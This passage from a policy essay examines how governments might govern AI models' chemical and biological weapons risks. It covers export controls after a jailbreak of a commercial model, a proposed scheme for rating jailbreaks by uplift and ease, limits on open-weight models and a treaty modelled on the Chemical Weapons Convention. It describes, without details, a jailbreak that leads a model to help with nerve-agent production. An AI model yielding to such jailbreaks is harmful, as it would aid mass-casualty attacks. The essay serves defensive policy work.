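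The main difficulty is that Anthropic hadn't sent its model abroad. Foreign users receive answers to their questions, but the model's weights stay on servers the company controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.

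The Commerce Department might reply that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak. People can also reverse-engineer a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but under the rules, sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export. The regulation on military intelligence also names particular countries, and Lutnick had restricted foreigners from all of them.

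An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful.

Export law would be an especially poor tool against chemical and biological weapons because it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, and citizens can attack their own country, as Aum Shinrikyo did in Japan. Under an order like Lutnick's, an American attacker would still have access to the model unless the company again switched it off for everyone.

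### Intervening without published criteria

Six days after the order, four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to restore access. A developer would need to know most of this in advance to comply with a standard.

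At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said no other agency had formally reviewed the order because the law didn't require it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler pointed to CAISI when asked who had analysed the risk. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached that view after the order, but outsiders can't tell what test the old safeguards failed.

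The White House's criteria for testing AI models are still secret. A June executive order set up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler warned that the department had "tools at our disposal" if developers didn't do so. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House completed the detailed framework in August but hadn't published it by September. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described it as a licensing system in practice and noted that the public still didn't know which models it covered.

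The office that would have to apply technical criteria is also weak. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the office had a small budget and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research.

There is a case for acting quickly on incomplete evidence. Taking a model offline for two weeks by mistake is harmful, but leaving one available while somebody uses it to start an epidemic could be far worse. This supports an emergency power like the one ARI proposes, with a short time limit and court review. It doesn't support keeping the general criteria secret, because a developer that can't predict what officials will object to will probably block more legitimate science.

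Anthropic is drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It has four criteria:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how much effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily people can find it.

The companies designed the ratings for cyberattacks but could adapt them to chemical and biological weapons. A jailbreak that makes a model name a precursor listed in any encyclopedia adds almost nothing, so the developer could fix it in the normal way. If a jailbreak instead made the model solve production problems for many nerve agents, worked on the first attempt and was circulating on a public forum, it would score high on all four criteria and could justify taking the model offline.

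Like a capability threshold, the first criterion needs a fixed starting point, or several unsafe models could excuse one another.

A standard could also make orders less disruptive. Anthropic had to cut off all users because it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans. If a developer had already vetted its scientific users, officials could suspend access to advanced chemistry or biology for everyone else and let approved laboratories continue.

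### Purchasing conditions

Governments can set conditions on what they buy without regulating the whole industry. SecureBio recommends that the US government require independent tests of biological capabilities for every model it buys or uses. A purchasing officer could also ask for separate tests of chemical capabilities and a limit on how often the model wrongly refuses requests.

These conditions matter most to companies that want government contracts. A developer with few government customers could ignore them, and one that gives its weights away may have nothing to sell. A company could also supply the government with a well-protected version of a model while offering the public a less protected one, so the conditions should cover every version.

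Purchasing power can also work against safeguards, because a large customer can punish a developer for keeping them. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Congress could reduce this danger by writing the weapons tests into procurement law, so that a single department couldn't waive them.

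### Liability and a safe harbour

If victims of an attack could sue the developer whose model had helped the attacker, developers would have a financial reason to prevent such attacks. SecureBio proposes combining the threat of lawsuits with a safe harbour, which is legal protection for developers that test and fix their models.

Liability is a weak deterrent for the largest disasters because no company can pay for them. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $1 billion a year. A developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be worth it to the public, but it would cost the developer's shareholders more than it saved them.

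The threat of liability is more useful against chemical attacks. A large developer could pay the full cost of an attack that did $2 billion of damage, so it would have to consider the whole risk. But the victims would first have to show that the model had helped. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, and an attacker might take many months to make a weapon, so the evidence might be gone unless the developer had flagged the conversations and kept them longer.

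A safe harbour would need limits to avoid rewarding developers for a single easy test. The protection should cover only the dangers that the evaluator tested, so a good result on a biology test would not protect a developer after a poison gas attack. It should also lapse when the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

### Pressure from rivals

Amazon's part in the Fable episode shows how effectively one company can check another. Amazon had the staff to find the jailbreak and the standing to get officials' attention. But it sells its own models, and a company could exaggerate a rival's flaw to delay a competing product. Amazon also has a large stake in Anthropic, so its motives here are hard to judge.

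A standard could use this expertise by letting companies report flaws in one another's models to a neutral body, which would try to reproduce each flaw before officials acted. The body should then run the same attack on the reporting company's own models. Anthropic did something similar when it tried the exploit on other models, but only after it had taken its own offline.

### Models outside the standard

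A determined attacker can avoid all these measures by using a model whose developer never adopted the standard. Open-weight models are the most obvious choice, and recent estimates put the best of them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability measured. SecureBio estimates about four months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI estimated 5 to 22 months in 2024. The methods differ, so the figures don't prove that the gap has narrowed by any exact amount.

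Developers of open-weight models have disclosed little about their protections against weapons misuse, apart from OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training data for gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta had released its latest models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral, a French developer, had published rules for screening users' requests but no tests of dangerous abilities.

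None of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 came from a Chinese developer, although Zhipu AI had promised to publish one. In SecureBio's tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered almost every restricted biology prompt.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, as Özcan and colleagues describe. But in a voluntary framework published in September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee told developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. This instruction is close to the filter that some Western researchers want, so it could be a starting point for a common rule. Outsiders can't tell how many Chinese developers follow the framework.

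### Why a recall comes too late

An order to withdraw an open-weight model can't retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded, which run without any contact with the developer. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99% of them obeyed an order to delete it, 100 people would still have it. Any of them could upload it again, perhaps under another name and after further training.

Licence terms don't prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes even though the licence forbade it. Someone planning a chemical or biological attack is even less likely to comply with a licence.

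A government could still order websites and cloud companies to remove the model. This would stop some casual users and make the model harder to find, but a person who already had a copy would keep it. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose acting before release, by letting developers publish more or less of a model depending on how well they have shown it to be safe.

### What a few months' delay is worth

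If open-weight models soon catch up, limits on closed models only delay an attacker. Suppose a new ability creates a 3% chance of a serious attack each year once anyone can use it without safeguards. A four-month delay would avoid about a 1% chance of an attack, and a 12-month delay would avoid a 3% chance. Even the shorter delay is worth a lot if the attack could kill thousands of people.

The delay is more useful if defenders use it to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected companies and agencies, which had about two months to find and repair weaknesses in their software before Fable reached the public. Within a few months, DNA suppliers could similarly update their screening, and hospitals could buy more antidotes to nerve agents. Four months is too short to develop, test and distribute most new vaccines. A standard should therefore require developers to restrict access and warn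 the relevant defenders when a model crosses a threshold.

### Using chips to reach foreign developers

The United States has some influence over foreign developers because many of them want American chips. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on foreign data centres that rent computing power to companies based in China and several other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will help give such a company computing power above a set threshold. The department published the threshold and invited comments, which is much fairer to companies than a private letter.

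The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a typical rate of use, that many chips would take about ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which American laws begin to cover a model. They could perform the 10²⁴ operations used to train the protein model ESM3 in less than six weeks. The rule could therefore slow a foreign chatbot developer without much affecting someone training a specialised biological model.

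*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) makes this objection to controls on computing power in general. It points out that Chinese companies have trained leading models on chips that the export rules allowed, and that small, specialised systems can be useful as weapons. Its examples are drones and a system for recognising parts of warships, so the paper doesn't show how much chemical or biological danger the controls miss. But it is right that a government should also test what models can do.

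The United States could still give foreign companies a reason to cooperate by granting chip licences more easily to developers that let an independent body test their weapons safeguards. This incentive would weaken as China made better chips of its own.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

A treaty could reach further than one country's laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and its 193 members promise never to make, keep or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Each member must use its own laws to apply these bans to people and companies on its territory.

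The system starts with declarations. A company that handles more than a set quantity of certain chemicals reports this to its government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The threshold is lower for more dangerous chemicals. It is one tonne a year for many chemicals on the second of the treaty's three lists, and 30 tonnes for those on the third, which industry uses in bulk.

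Inspectors then visit a selection of the declared plants. They compare the records with the equipment and stocks, and can take samples. To protect trade secrets, they can set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty.

Any member can also demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. The system is good at checking ordinary companies but much weaker against a government that lies. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its weapons, yet OPCW investigators later found that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons.

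A Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts follows new research and advises the OPCW's director-general. It can warn that a list is out of date, but only the member states can change the list.

### What the OPCW has said about AI

In March 2026 the OPCW published a report on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, writes that the OPCW is concerned that AI tools which can help chemists model molecules, plan how to make them and predict how poisonous they are could also make it easier to design harmful chemicals. The OPCW wants AI companies to work with it and its members to agree on common norms.

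It can't require a company to hand over test results or consult it before releasing a model. Sofi would make developers disclose their tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. He also wants permanent contacts between developers and the OPCW, which would help correct the neglect of chemistry in developers' published tests.

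The OPCW would need to be careful about what it received. Its members include Russia, which Britain holds responsible for the Novichok attack in Salisbury. A detailed report on how to extract nerve agent knowledge from a popular model could be as useful to a weapons programme as to an inspector. Developers could give the OPCW's experts overall results and general descriptions of weaknesses, and share the prompts and answers only with a national institute.

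### Why biology has no inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans biological weapons but created no inspectors. It has a small support unit to help its members, who are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, though many don't.

Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection has some merit. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment, and a government could destroy an incriminating culture before inspectors arrived, then grow another from a tiny sample. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining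 the convention. But without inspections, honest members can't prove that they comply.

### What could transfer to AI

Training a frontier model, like running a chemical plant, takes a large building, specialised equipment and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide and inspectors have a site to visit. Once a model is finished, anyone with one copy can make any number of others. A treaty could therefore control training much better than weights that are already public.

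Several parts of the chemical system would suit that task:

| Chemical system | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|
| Companies declare listed chemicals above set quantities | Developers declare large training runs, and smaller ones that use restricted biological or chemical data |
| Instruments report only relevant chemicals | Software searches the training data on the developer's premises and reports only hazardous documents |
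| Independent scientists advise on new research | Chemists, biologists and AI researchers recommend changes to filters and tests |
| Members may not sell some listed chemicals to countries outside the treaty | Members withhold chips and cloud computing from developers in countries outside the agreement |

The trade restriction is particularly useful because it gives countries a reason to join. It would work only if the main suppliers of chips and cloud computing took part. Even then, China could rely on its own suppliers.

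The OPCW also requires laboratories that want to analyse its samples to pass regular tests, in which they identify chemicals hidden in a mixture. An AI agreement could test its verifiers in the same way, using harmless stand-ins. The organisers would train a model on invented facts about a fictional poison, add a safeguard to conceal them, and ask each verifier to uncover the facts. A verifier that repeatedly failed would lose its licence.

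A treaty could take many years to negotiate, since governments spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A few countries could start sooner by accepting one another's tests. If UK AISI tested a model's chemical safeguards, for example, American and European regulators could rely on the result, and the developer would need to meet only one set of requirements.
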